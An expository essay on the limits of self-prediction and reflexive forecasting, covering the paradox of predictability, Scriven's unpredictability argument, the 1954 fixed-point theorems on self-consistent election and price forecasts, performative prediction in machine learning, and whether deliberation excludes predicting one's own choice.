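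An agent could also leave most of its self-model unexpanded and work out only the parts that a question requires, which programmers call lazy evaluation. The model refers to itself as a quine does, so it omits nothing by design, even though the agent never has room to write it all out. If someone asks what the agent's model of itself forecasts for tomorrow's temperature, the agent expands the model by one level and stops. If someone asks what the agent will answer to this very question, each expansion may require another. A proponent of the idea says the interesting question is which queries such a model can answer, even in principle, and how fast. Lazy evaluation deals with much of the storage problem but not with the time an answer may take.

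An incomplete model may also be good enough. Another participant in the discussion of *Embedded World-Models* cites Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that an agent will act sub-optimally unless its model has exactly the same structure as the world. The doorstop is a counterexample because it has only one state, yet nothing could keep the door open better.

### What coarse models can foresee

Another reader in that discussion suggests that the agent could make a low-resolution simulation of its own behaviour, called "Approximate Self", and use it for its predictions. The reader thinks people do something similar when they prepare for a conversation by imagining what a reasonable person would say. A reply adds that the agent would have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations. This involves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one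 already knows. A method called logical induction addresses this problem.

A coarse model uses a translation T that discards detail. It is exact if it meets the same condition as any other model, g(T(x)) = T(f(x)) for every state x. The simpler rule g then predicts the coarse description correctly without the discarded detail. Suppose a machine moves 1,000 tokens among 50 boxes by a complicated rule that never adds or removes a token. Finding the arrangement after a million moves may require a million steps of calculation, but the total will still be 1,000. Here T counts the tokens and g leaves the count unchanged.

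Computational irreducibility does not rule out self-prediction. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later detailed states faster than running it step by step. A part of such a process cannot produce the whole detailed history ahead of time, but a coarse quantity may follow a rule that takes far fewer steps to compute. For example, a chess program may have no quicker way to find its next move than to complete its search, but it can still predict that it will move within two minutes if a timer ends the search at that point. The prediction accounts for the time spent making it, because the timer counts that time too.

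How far ahead a coarse model can predict depends on the system and the question. A small program can correctly predict that a large computer with no work to do will stay idle for a year. But a coarse model fails when the outcome depends on the details it leaves out. If the token machine sounds an alarm whenever a certain box is empty, the total number of tokens isn't enough to predict when the alarm will sound, and running the machine may be the only way to find out. A coarse forecast can also change the quantity it predicts, as the server's forecast of its total load does.

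## Why can't a predictor inside a deterministic world foresee everything?

A predictor with unlimited memory and speed would not face the limits of size and time that constrain a self-model. In a deterministic world, the laws and the state of the universe at one time fix every later state. If such a predictor lived in that world and knew the laws and one past state, it would seem able to calculate everything that will happen, as Laplace claimed.

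Now suppose the predictor must say what a counterpredictive device will do. At 11:59 it prints a prediction P, either 0 or 1. The device reads the printout and at noon displays 1 − P. The prediction is true only if

P = 1 − P

The only number that satisfies this equation is 1/2, which the predictor is not allowed to print. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. The predictor's calculation seems guaranteed to be correct because the universe is deterministic, yet the device seems certain to make it wrong.

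Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor prints 0 by default whenever it finds no solution. The device then displays 1. Anyone who knows the set-up, including the predictor, can work this out in advance, but the knowledge is as useless to the predictor as it was to the bettor facing the switch.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics no predictor can fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers say that some of his arguments concern limits of capacity, such as a machine's difficulty in describing its own act of describing. Another argument draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic contains questions its axioms cannot settle. In this argument, a computer would have to predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers object that a better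 computer could respond to every mathematical question with an error message, which is easy to predict. Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper took the impossibility of self-prediction to suggest that the universe as a whole is indeterministic.

Donald MacKay applied the idea to people. He supposed that the brain works mechanically and that a computer predicts a woman's choice from complete information about her brain. The prediction may be correct as long as she doesn't know about it. If she comes to believe it, her brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes the brain that makes the choice. MacKay held that she would therefore be wrong to accept the prediction, and that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it.

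Rummens and Cuypers point out that this conclusion depends on an unusual idea of truth. MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person hears and believes it. By that standard, "the bath will overflow" is not true if someone who heard it would turn off the tap, even when nobody hears it and the bath does overflow. Hearing a prediction can also affect your brain without changing your choice. If a friend predicts that you will order paella, you may order it anyway.

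Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with published forecasts that defeat themselves, such as the pollster George Gallup's forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the American presidency. He noticed that an unannounced prediction can also defeat itself if the predictor acts on it. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record shows that he expects another accident, and the driver may take more care as a result.

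Scriven's argument does not need even this kind of disclosure. His chooser has at least two options and cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option she gets. She has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. If it implies that she will take a certain option, she will take a different one. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all. Scriven considered this a stronger result than the familiar point that some predictions have to stay private: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

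An onlooker may still foresee her choice if she doesn't care about surprising him or doesn't know what he knows. She also can't prove everyone wrong if five predictors each name a different one of her five options.

### Can both sides finish their calculations?

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this proof. To predict the choice, the predictor has to work out what the chooser will calculate. To find out the prediction, the chooser has to work out what the predictor will calculate. The proof requires both of them to finish, but each one's task grows with the amount of calculation the other does. Suppose the predictor can perform p steps and the chooser c steps, and each needs at least one step more than the other has. Then both can finish only if

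p ≥ c + 1 and c ≥ p + 1

No two numbers satisfy both conditions, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to assume that real requirements are any more compatible. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct because the chooser never discovers it. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

In "Scriven on Human Unpredictability", David Lewis and Jane Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. But they deny that Scriven showed what he wanted to show, that a single chooser could defeat every possible predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time would not help. If the predictor also had unlimited time, each might wait forever for the other to finish, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

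Reversing its prediction does not help a predictor against a chooser who can finish the same calculation. As Lewis and Richardson explain, the chooser copies the whole procedure, however many reversals it includes, and acts against the final result.

A device that reads the prediction avoids the difficulty about calculation, because it doesn't have to calculate the prediction itself. Rummens and Cuypers also fix the time at which the predictor must answer. Without a deadline, a fast enough predictor could succeed by waiting until the device had no time to react, but they argue that this would hardly count as prediction. With a minute between the printout and the display, one simple circuit can prove wrong every predictor that has to report to it. The stronger conclusion that Lewis and Richardson said Scriven could not draw therefore holds for predictions that the device receives.

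### Inside and outside the universe

Rummens and Cuypers conclude, by counting equations, that determinism guarantees predictability only for an external predictor. Let P be the prediction made inside the universe and A be what the device displays. The initial state of the universe fixes both. An external observer's forecast, P*, is not an event in the universe, so she can set it equal to A whatever A turns out to be. In the default case, P is 0, A is 1 and P* is 1.

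An embedded predictor cannot freely set its prediction P to match the action A, because the initial state already fixes both. Requiring P = A as well gives three equations for two unknowns, which may have no solution. On this view, Scriven confused two claims: that information about the universe can imply what the chooser will do, and that somebody inside the universe can turn that information into a correct prediction. The first can be true even if the second is false.

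The same reasoning explains how his chooser can defeat a predictor without receiving anything from it. She and the predictor share a past, from which she can work out P. She could not defeat the external observer in this way, because she would have to make A the opposite of P*. Since P* equals A, her action would have to be the opposite of itself.

The external observer is the weak point of this diagnosis. According to Takács, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers objects that lacking a body is not enough to make a predictor external. If something in the universe can carry out the predictor's method, it can calculate the forecast and do the opposite. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, concedes that it is unclear what powers an observer outside the universe would have, and that this is probably a good reason to drop the concept. The main point does not depend on such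 an observer. The state and the laws determine what the device will display, but no true statement of what it will display can reach the device in time.

### The halting problem

Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's theorem that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H to predict its own behaviour. The second program would run for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stop if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

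According to Takács, Gijsbers holds that the paradox of predictability arises even if the predictor reveals nothing and is not a physical object. The paradox only requires that a system in the universe be able to run the procedure that produces the prediction. That system can then run it on itself and do something other than what the procedure predicts.

Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that undecidability explains every case. In the default case, everyone can work out that the predictor will print 0 and the device will display 1. He also thinks we can't learn much about people from such an artificial example.

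Rummens seems right that undecidability is not the common root of the two arguments. Turing's problem is hard because a program may run for any length of time, whereas the behaviour of a device with two possible inputs and a deadline at noon can be written out in full. Both arguments do share the step of taking an answer and doing the opposite. Gijsbers's version extends the argument to devices that receive no message and have to calculate the prediction themselves. But it counts only against predictors that use the procedure the device runs, so a predictor that uses a different one may well be correct.

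### Can anything in the universe know its total state?

Ismael's 2019 paper argues that part of the answer lies in physics. She calls a part of the universe a natural oracle if it can predict all future events from its knowledge of the past, and she argues that determinism does not imply that natural oracles are possible. In Newton's physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if the list is complete. Otherwise, another object could exert a force that changes the outcome. A predictor inside the universe can keep adding to its list forever without learning that it is complete.

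Relativity makes the gap easier to see, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose a star flares at 11:59, nine million kilometres from the device. The light arrives about half a minute later and could affect what the device does at noon, but no signal from the flare can reach the predictor before it prints its answer. To foresee the flare from earlier observations of the star, the predictor would need to know everything that could affect the star, and some of those influences would also be too far away for any signal to reach the predictor in time.

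On this account, a predictor that knew the total state would in effect have information from the future. Passing that information to a counterpredictive device would resemble a time traveller's attempt to kill his grandfather. Ismael concludes that the state of the whole universe can fix the future, but that no event follows necessarily from any set of earlier events that something inside the universe could have used to prevent it.

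This is a good reason to doubt that natural oracles exist, but it does not explain why the predictor fails against this particular device. Ignorance of distant stars would very rarely make a forecast about a well-shielded switch wrong. Interference explains why a forecast that the switch receives is wrong every time, and Ismael herself says that a full resolution needs both parts.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the paradox does not depend on knowledge, because a predictor could guess the total state and happen to be right. In his example, Avi makes an educated guess about the laws of nature and the state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to build a counterpredictive device, calculate what her guess implies about the device's behavior, and feed the result into the device. If Trey does all this correctly, Avi's guess must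 be wrong, and revising it will not help. Her best chance of being right about the distant past would seem to be to talk Trey out of his plan.

Dorst's solution relies on the Humean view of laws, named after David Hume. On this view, a law is a pattern in everything that ever happens and does not make anything happen. The device's response to the prediction therefore helps determine the laws, so guessing the laws helps make the guess false. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody someone is playing by striking a note on the same piano. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, had adapted Scriven's argument to discuss acting against a revealed prediction. Dorst reports that her book of that year used the paradox to support the Humean view. Her 2019 paper takes the different approach described above.

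The Humean solution works only if future events do not yet exist when Avi makes her guess. Dorst admits that the simplest theory that meets this condition, on which only the present exists, appears to conflict with some of the best physical theories.

Avi's position may also be less mysterious than it looks. In a deterministic universe, her guess, Trey's plan and the device all follow from the same past. Her position seems strange because we imagine her free to make any guess while that past stays the same. In any history where her guess is right, Trey miscalculates, loses interest or builds a faulty device. No future event has to cause her guess to be wrong. This removes much of the reason to want the deeper explanation that Dorst is looking for, though it does not supply one.

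Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think no such explanation is needed. According to Dorst, they make a compelling case that a perfect predictor and a working counterpredictive device logically cannot meet in the way described, and that this needs no further explanation. He notes that Turing's readers did not ask what prevents a program like H from existing. If Garrett and Joaquin are right, one can resolve the paradox without denying that a natural oracle is possible, since an oracle could exist in a universe where no counterpredictive device ever receives its predictions.

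### Secrecy, codes and silence

The simplest way to predict the device correctly is to keep the prediction secret from it, which works if the device responds only to messages. Rummens accepts that a correct prediction can exist as a physical record in a computer's memory or a person's brain, but the predictor cannot reveal it to the device without making it false. Secrecy may not be enough if the device can work out the prediction for itself, as Scriven's chooser shows.

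Secrecy is also hard to maintain once the predictor uses the prediction. Building on his work with Cuypers, Rummens argues that someone who secretly knows what a person will do, and uses that knowledge, must act on it in dealing with them. Those dealings may reveal the prediction. For example, a shopkeeper who predicts that a contrary customer will buy the blue coat may put the blue coats by the door, and the customer may guess why and buy a red one. The dealings may also change the outcome without revealing the prediction. If the shopkeeper orders so many blue coats that he has to cut their price, the customer may think they are of poor quality and not buy one. In either case the customer's action again depends on the prediction, and there may be no prediction that comes out true.

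A predictor could instead state its prediction in a form that the device cannot read. Ismael's device with two lamps responds only to predictions in one form, so it would not respond to one in a sealed envelope or a foreign language. But an engineer could add a scanner or a translator, and Ismael notes that more complex devices could recognise predictions in many forms.

The predictor could also say only that the device will do the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. Scriven grants that such general predictions can be true, but they give little information when there are many options. If a device can open any of a hundred doors and receives the prediction "door 17", an onlooker learns only that it will open one of the other ninety-nine.

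Finally, the predictor may decline to answer. This avoids a false prediction, but Rummens counts both silence and a random choice as failures to predict. Silence may even leave the predictor where it started. If the device displays 1 whenever it receives nothing, the predictor can correctly predict the 1, as long as it never tells the device.

### What follows for determinism and for people

The argument proves that no predictor inside the universe can give a true and specific prediction, in advance, to every device that could receive it, but it does not prove that every universe contains a prediction that fails. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described possible universes in which a man reads a book of his whole life story and everything in it still comes true. Rummens and Cuypers cannot rule out such a universe, but they call it a "quirky exception" because each time the man reads about his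 future, what he reads must happen to leave that future unchanged.

The argument also does not show that determinism is false, since the paradox assumes determinism from the start. Scriven says his theorem refutes determinism if the word means that one could in principle infer every event in advance. He prefers to define it as the possibility of explaining events afterwards, which his theorem does not rule out. Takács claims that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", but she includes predictability in the definition. She refutes the claim that a predictor could calculate every event, but the past may still fix the future.

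The conclusion about people is weaker than Scriven's title suggests. A simple circuit can be built to do the opposite of what is predicted, just as a person can choose to, so this kind of unpredictability is no sign of free will. Most people also defy predictions only some of the time. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people reject a prediction about themselves under certain conditions, for instance when they discover that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. They call this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control" and argue that it can exist in a deterministic universe. Someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour mend a shed tomorrow may see no reason to refuse, and the prediction will then be correct even though he has heard it.

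## When a forecast changes its outcome, can any forecast come true?

The counterpredictive device allowed only two predictions and made both false. Many real forecasters have a wider choice. A pollster can predict any share of the vote from 0 to 100% for a candidate, and voters who hear the figure may shift only a little, so some announced share might still match the result.

Let p be the announced forecast and v(p) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The function v describes only the content effect. As before, a forecast is self-consistent if

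v(p) = p

Suppose 45% of voters would choose a certain candidate if nobody published a forecast, or if the published forecast showed a tie. Some voters like to back a winner, so each extra point in the forecast gains her a fifth of a point:

v(p) = 0.45 + 0.2(p − 0.5)

If a pollster announces that a candidate will get 45% of the vote, she looks like a loser and gets 44%. If the pollster announces 44% instead, she gets 43.8%. Both results fit v(p) = 0.35 + 0.2p, where p is the announced share and v(p) is the share she gets. The forecast comes true when v(p) = p, which gives 0.8p = 0.35, so p = 43.75%.

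### The 1954 results

Morgenstern thought that the effects of publishing an economic forecast necessarily make it wrong. A forecaster who corrects for the public's reaction has to publish a new figure, and the public then reacts to that one, so there seems to be a regress. Two papers from 1954 showed that a correct figure can still exist. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published lead can attract voters (a bandwagon effect) or drive them to the trailing side (an underdog effect). Both papers assumed that the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast, which means roughly that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under those conditions, at least one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it comes true after people react to it.

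To prove that some forecast of a single vote share comes true, let g(p) = v(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast p. A vote share cannot be below 0 or above 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there v(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument geometrically. An unbroken line drawn inside a square from the left side to the right side must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

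This is the simplest case of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. (A closed set includes its own edges, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The general version applies to forecasts made up of several numbers. For example, the possible vote shares of three parties form a triangle, and each forecast is a point in it. If the result changes continuously with the forecast, at least one possible forecast would come true for all three parties at once.

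The range of allowed forecasts must also include its endpoints to guarantee that some forecast can come true. Suppose the result always lies halfway between the forecast and 100%. Then only a forecast of 100% comes true, so a pollster limited to forecasts below 100% could not give a correct one.

### Jumps

Continuity is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a candidate gets 55% of the vote if the forecast puts her below 50%, but a forecast of 50% or more makes some of her supporters stay at home, and she gets 45%. Forecasts below 50% are then too low and all others are too high, so none comes true. The graph of v jumps down across the diagonal without touching it. An upward jump doesn't rule out a correct forecast. If she got 45% after a forecast below 50% and 55% after any other, a forecast of either 45% or 55% would come true.

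The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices. Strictly speaking he is right, because nobody can cast half a vote, so v moves in steps. But if no two of a million voters switch at the same forecast, v never jumps by more than one vote, and some forecast will be within one vote of the result. The objection is serious only when many people react to the same threshold, as with the 50% threshold above.

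Forecasting a probability can make an accurate forecast possible when no yes-or-no forecast would come true. Suppose a switch goes up with probability 1 − p when the announced probability of "up" is p. A forecast of 1/2 solves p = 1 − p, and the switch then goes up half the time. Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, similarly argued that people's reactions to prophecies can remain predictable in probabilistic terms if they maximise expected utility. However, a sudden change in the reaction can remove the solution. If a switch goes up whenever p is below 1/2 and down otherwise, no announced probability is correct. Announcing 1/2, for example, makes the switch certain to go down.

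### Finding the forecast by correcting mistakes

A forecaster may fail to find a self-consistent forecast even when one exists. Suppose voters in another election rally strongly to whoever is behind:

v(p) = 0.45 − 1.5(p − 0.5)

A forecast of 48% would come true. A pollster who doesn't know this announces 45%, and the result is 52.5%. If she uses each result as her next forecast, and voters react in the same way each time, her first four forecasts are 45%, 52.5%, 41.25% and 58.1%. Each error is one and a half times as large as the one before. The straight line cannot hold for ever, since a share must stay between 0 and 100%. If v is kept within those limits, her forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 100%.

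The same method works well in the first election, where the forecasts run 45, 44, 43.8, 43.76 and each error is a fifth of the one before. The results differ because of the slope of v, which is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the forecast. Repeated correction settles on a solution if the slope at that solution is between −1 and 1 and the forecaster starts close enough. The server's forecasts of its own load settled because the slope was −1/2.

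The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem required a series of corrections to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake. Their theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists, and 48% is correct in the second election whether or not the corrections converge.

The pollster can still learn the answer even though this method fails. If she moves her forecast only halfway towards each result, her forecasts are 45, 48.75, 47.81, 48.05 and soon settle at 48%. If she knows that v is a straight line, she can calculate it from two elections and solve for p.

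### Does the forecaster have to know v?

To announce the right figure the first time, a forecaster has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation, including the one for how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. Suppose that in the second election only half as many voters react as the pollster expects. The slope is then −0.75, her forecast of 48% produces 46.5%, and the correct forecast would have been 47.1%.

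Political scientists don't know v nearly this well. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published findings conflict on how strong bandwagon and underdog effects are. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still disagree about whether early leaders usually extend their lead or lose some of it, so even the sign of the slope is uncertain.

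Small forecasting errors can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended the 1954 work in 1964, using the "cobweb" model of farm prices, in which farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price at harvest. The price swings less and less and approaches equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect and certain stability conditions hold, but it never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect.

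*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) calls the theorem "logically impeccable" and says that critics can challenge only its assumptions. Harel thinks several have succeeded, and concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. Harel also reports the harshest verdict, from *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (Henshel, 1995), that the theorem may be true of an empty set. That seems too strong, because millions of voters with different habits and loyalties could easily produce a nearly continuous v, at least away from thresholds such as 50%. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) claims more modestly that at least one correct prediction exists in *most* self-defeating cases.

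Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) raises another objection, from within economics. Jordan studied a general model of trade under uncertainty and asked whether a public prediction could be statistically correct if people believed it. He found that such a prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result may therefore not hold for forecasts that respond to a rich flow of information.

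Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, argued that the burden of Simon's proof is not really mathematical. They rejected the view that people's reactions to social knowledge are a marginal irregularity that science can correct for. Their criticism bears on whether v exists. Voters who learn that a pollster has adjusted her figure to allow for their reaction may respond to the adjustment as well as to the figure. The same announced 48% could then lead to different results, depending on what voters believe about how she arrived at it. Simon's theorem cannot rule this out because it applies only to a fixed function v.

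Palacio-Vera's own model partly supports the 1954 conclusion. In it, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Depositors who join a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded are hermits. Both revise their expectations after a mistake. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. When trackers fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

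### Performative prediction

In machine learning, the forecaster usually doesn't know v but can try many times. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) began the study of this problem, which they called performative prediction. D(θ) is again the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ.

Unlike an election forecast, a bank's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, based on features such as income. Applicants may react by changing those features, for example by closing a credit line to look safer, and they may also become more or less likely to repay. The model may be too simple to predict perfectly even if nobody reacted to it, so the condition v(p) = p is too strict. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with two weaker conditions. Let Risk(φ, D) be the average error of a model φ on data from the distribution D.

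θ is stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) for every model φ

θ is optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every model φ

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data that its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data contain no evidence against the model, even though another model might have had a smaller error on the data it would have produced.

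Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(f − 0.5) when the forecast probability of heads is f. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. If error means the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the average error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast, which minimises this average, is 83.3%. That forecast is false, since the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time, but the average error falls to 0.1833. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than overstating the chance adds to it. A forecaster who cares only about a small error may therefore have a reason not to announce the stable forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by making the outcome more predictable "steering", in contrast to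 learning.

### When retraining converges

Retraining is the machine-learning counterpart of the pollster's corrections. The bank deploys a model, collects the data that follow, finds the model with the smallest error on those data, and deploys that one instead. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

As before, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model's parameters. The number γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. The number β measures how strongly changes in the data or the parameters affect the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever εβ/γ is below 1.

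For a single-number forecast scored by squared error, γ/β is 1. The theorem then matches the two election examples. The pollster's corrections converge in the first, where the sensitivity is 0.2, and diverge in the second, where it is 1.5.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives this theorem as the basic result and notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the error is a linear function of the parameter, so γ is zero. The only stable value is 0, but retraining from any other starting point jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, even when people hardly react to the forecast, however small ε is.

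A stable model exists under much weaker conditions. There is one whenever the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, ε is finite, and the error is continuous and convex (it never curves downwards as the parameters change). As in the elections, a solution can exist even if simple correction doesn't find it. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ and small changes in the data cause only limited changes in the error. A bank that retrains until its model stops changing may then end up with nearly the smallest error possible.

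### Newer results

Plain retraining uses only the latest data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than is possible with plain retraining. The pollster who moved only halfway towards each result benefited similarly, because each of her forecasts kept part of the previous one.

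Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a stronger result that needs no limit on sensitivity. The outcome may depend on the forecast in any way, jumps included, as long as it stays within bounds. Perdomo points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. His method uses an algorithm designed to withstand an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, keeps the rule used in each round, and then picks one of those rules at random for each new case. The forecaster doesn't need to know v in advance, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it.

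The method guarantees calibration, meaning that forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within chosen groups. The switch described earlier goes up if the forecast is below 50% and down otherwise. A forecaster who announces 49% or 51% at random is right on average, because the switch goes up half the time. But it goes up after every 49% forecast. Perdomo's worked cases use tests that change continuously with the forecast, and such tests barely distinguish 49% from 51%. His result can therefore hold even when every individual forecast about such a switch is wrong.

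The method also needs many cases in which people react to forecasts by the same rule, and each person's outcome must depend only on that person's features and forecast. Predicting heart disease for thousands of patients may come close to meeting these conditions. A presidential election does not, because everybody gets the same forecast and the next election may be four years away. For a single event like this, the forecaster still has to know or guess v.

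Rodemann and colleagues ask how well a model's results on existing users carry over to new people when both groups react to its predictions. They prove limits on how much the results can differ between the groups, and find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They were surprised to find that retraining on data already distorted by the predictions can tighten these limits. They illustrate the limits with real data from a setting where officials use predictions to assign people to job training.

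### When several forecasts would come true

At most one forecast can be self-consistent if the slope of v is below 1 everywhere, as it is in both elections. Several can be self-consistent when people copy one another strongly enough. Suppose 10% of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money today if the forecast is 30% or less, and 90% will do so if it is 70% or more. In between, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds two points to the outcome. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would all come true.

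Repeated correction would never settle on 50% unless it started there. From 51%, the forecasts rise to 52, 54, 58, 66, 82 and then 90%, and from 49% they fall to 10% in the same way. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both stable, but announcing 90% destroys the bank. An analyst who announces 90% will still be exactly right, and her record will look as good as if she had announced 10%.

Perdomo shows that calibration can be an even worse guide to accuracy. In an extreme case, the organisers of a fair decide whether to hold it by spinning a wheel that lands on "yes" with the probability a forecaster announces. Every forecast is then self-consistent. If she always announces 50%, she is perfectly calibrated, yet her average squared error is 0.25, the largest possible for a fixed forecast here. If she always announces 0% or always announces 100%, her error is zero.

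Choosing the forecast with the smallest error would rule out 50%, but she would still have to choose between 0% and 100%, and her choice would determine whether the fair takes place. The bank's analyst has the same kind of choice between 10% and 90%, and has to make it on grounds other than accuracy, such as what a run would do to the depositors. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* argues that rewarding a forecaster for accuracy doesn't even ensure a self-consistent forecast.

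## Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

The bank's analyst settled the outcome by choosing a forecast. A person making up her mind is in a similar position, except that the outcome is her own act. Suppose she is deciding between red and white wine. An onlooker would predict her order by working out how she will weigh the taste, the price and the food. If she predicts it in the same way, she has to weigh those things herself, and because that is how she makes the choice, she has chosen by the time she finishes.

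Many philosophers conclude that deliberating about a choice excludes predicting it. Rabinowicz (2002) examines two versions of this view in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*. The weak thesis is that people don't assign an option probability 0 or 1 while they are choosing whether to take it. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, is that they don't assign it any probability. Levi applies the strong thesis only to the choice a person is making now, so she can still assign probabilities to other people's choices and to her own later ones.

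The strong thesis seems to threaten evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how probable good consequences are given that the agent performs it. The usual formula for the probability of a consequence B given an act A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

This has no value if P(A) has none. Rabinowicz thinks the theory could survive, because an agent might have a probability for B given A without having one for A.

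### Betting on one's own acts

The main argument for the strong thesis treats probability as a willingness to bet. Suppose you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket for £90 that pays £200 if it rains. Your betting rate for rain is 90/200, so your probability of rain is 0.45. The rate should stay the same if the price and the prize both double.

Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and would choose coffee only if it gained her more than £4. Someone offers her a ticket that costs £10 and pays £15 if she has coffee. She would gain £5, so she buys it and has coffee. A ticket that costs £4 and pays £6 would gain her only £2, so she declines it and has tea. Both tickets have the same ratio of price to prize, but she buys only the first. Spohn argued in 1977 that only the gain matters in such bets, not the odds. Ana therefore has no betting rate for coffee, and if probabilities are betting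 rates, she has no probability for it either.

Rabinowicz objects that buying the ticket is not the same as deciding to have coffee. Ana would lose £10 if she bought the ticket and then had tea, so the argument works only if she is certain she would have coffee after buying it. She could be certain of that if she were sure of her own rationality, but then she could also be sure which drink she will choose, which the weak thesis rules out.

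A revised argument avoids this assumption. Ana thinks she is unlikely to have coffee, but the offer of the ticket makes it likely, so no bet can measure the probability she had before the offer. Rabinowicz replies that a bet on next week's coffee would have the same effect, yet Levi accepts that she can assign a probability to that. The effect would disappear if Ana forgot the bet as soon as she made it, but a defender of the strong thesis can reply that a bet on a present choice leaves no time to forget. In both cases, the bet interferes with the act whose probability it is meant to measure. This is a reason to distrust the bet as a measure, but not yet a reason to think that Ana has no probability for the act.

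Levi treats the bet and the act as one combined choice. Suppose the ticket pays if Ana has tea. Even if the ticket costs as much as it pays, buying it and having tea is as good as just having tea. Levi infers that her betting rate for tea, if she has one, is 1, so coffee has probability 0. He also holds that an option she is certain not to take is not open to her. The rules of rational choice would then forbid only options she could not choose. He avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for tea and coffee.

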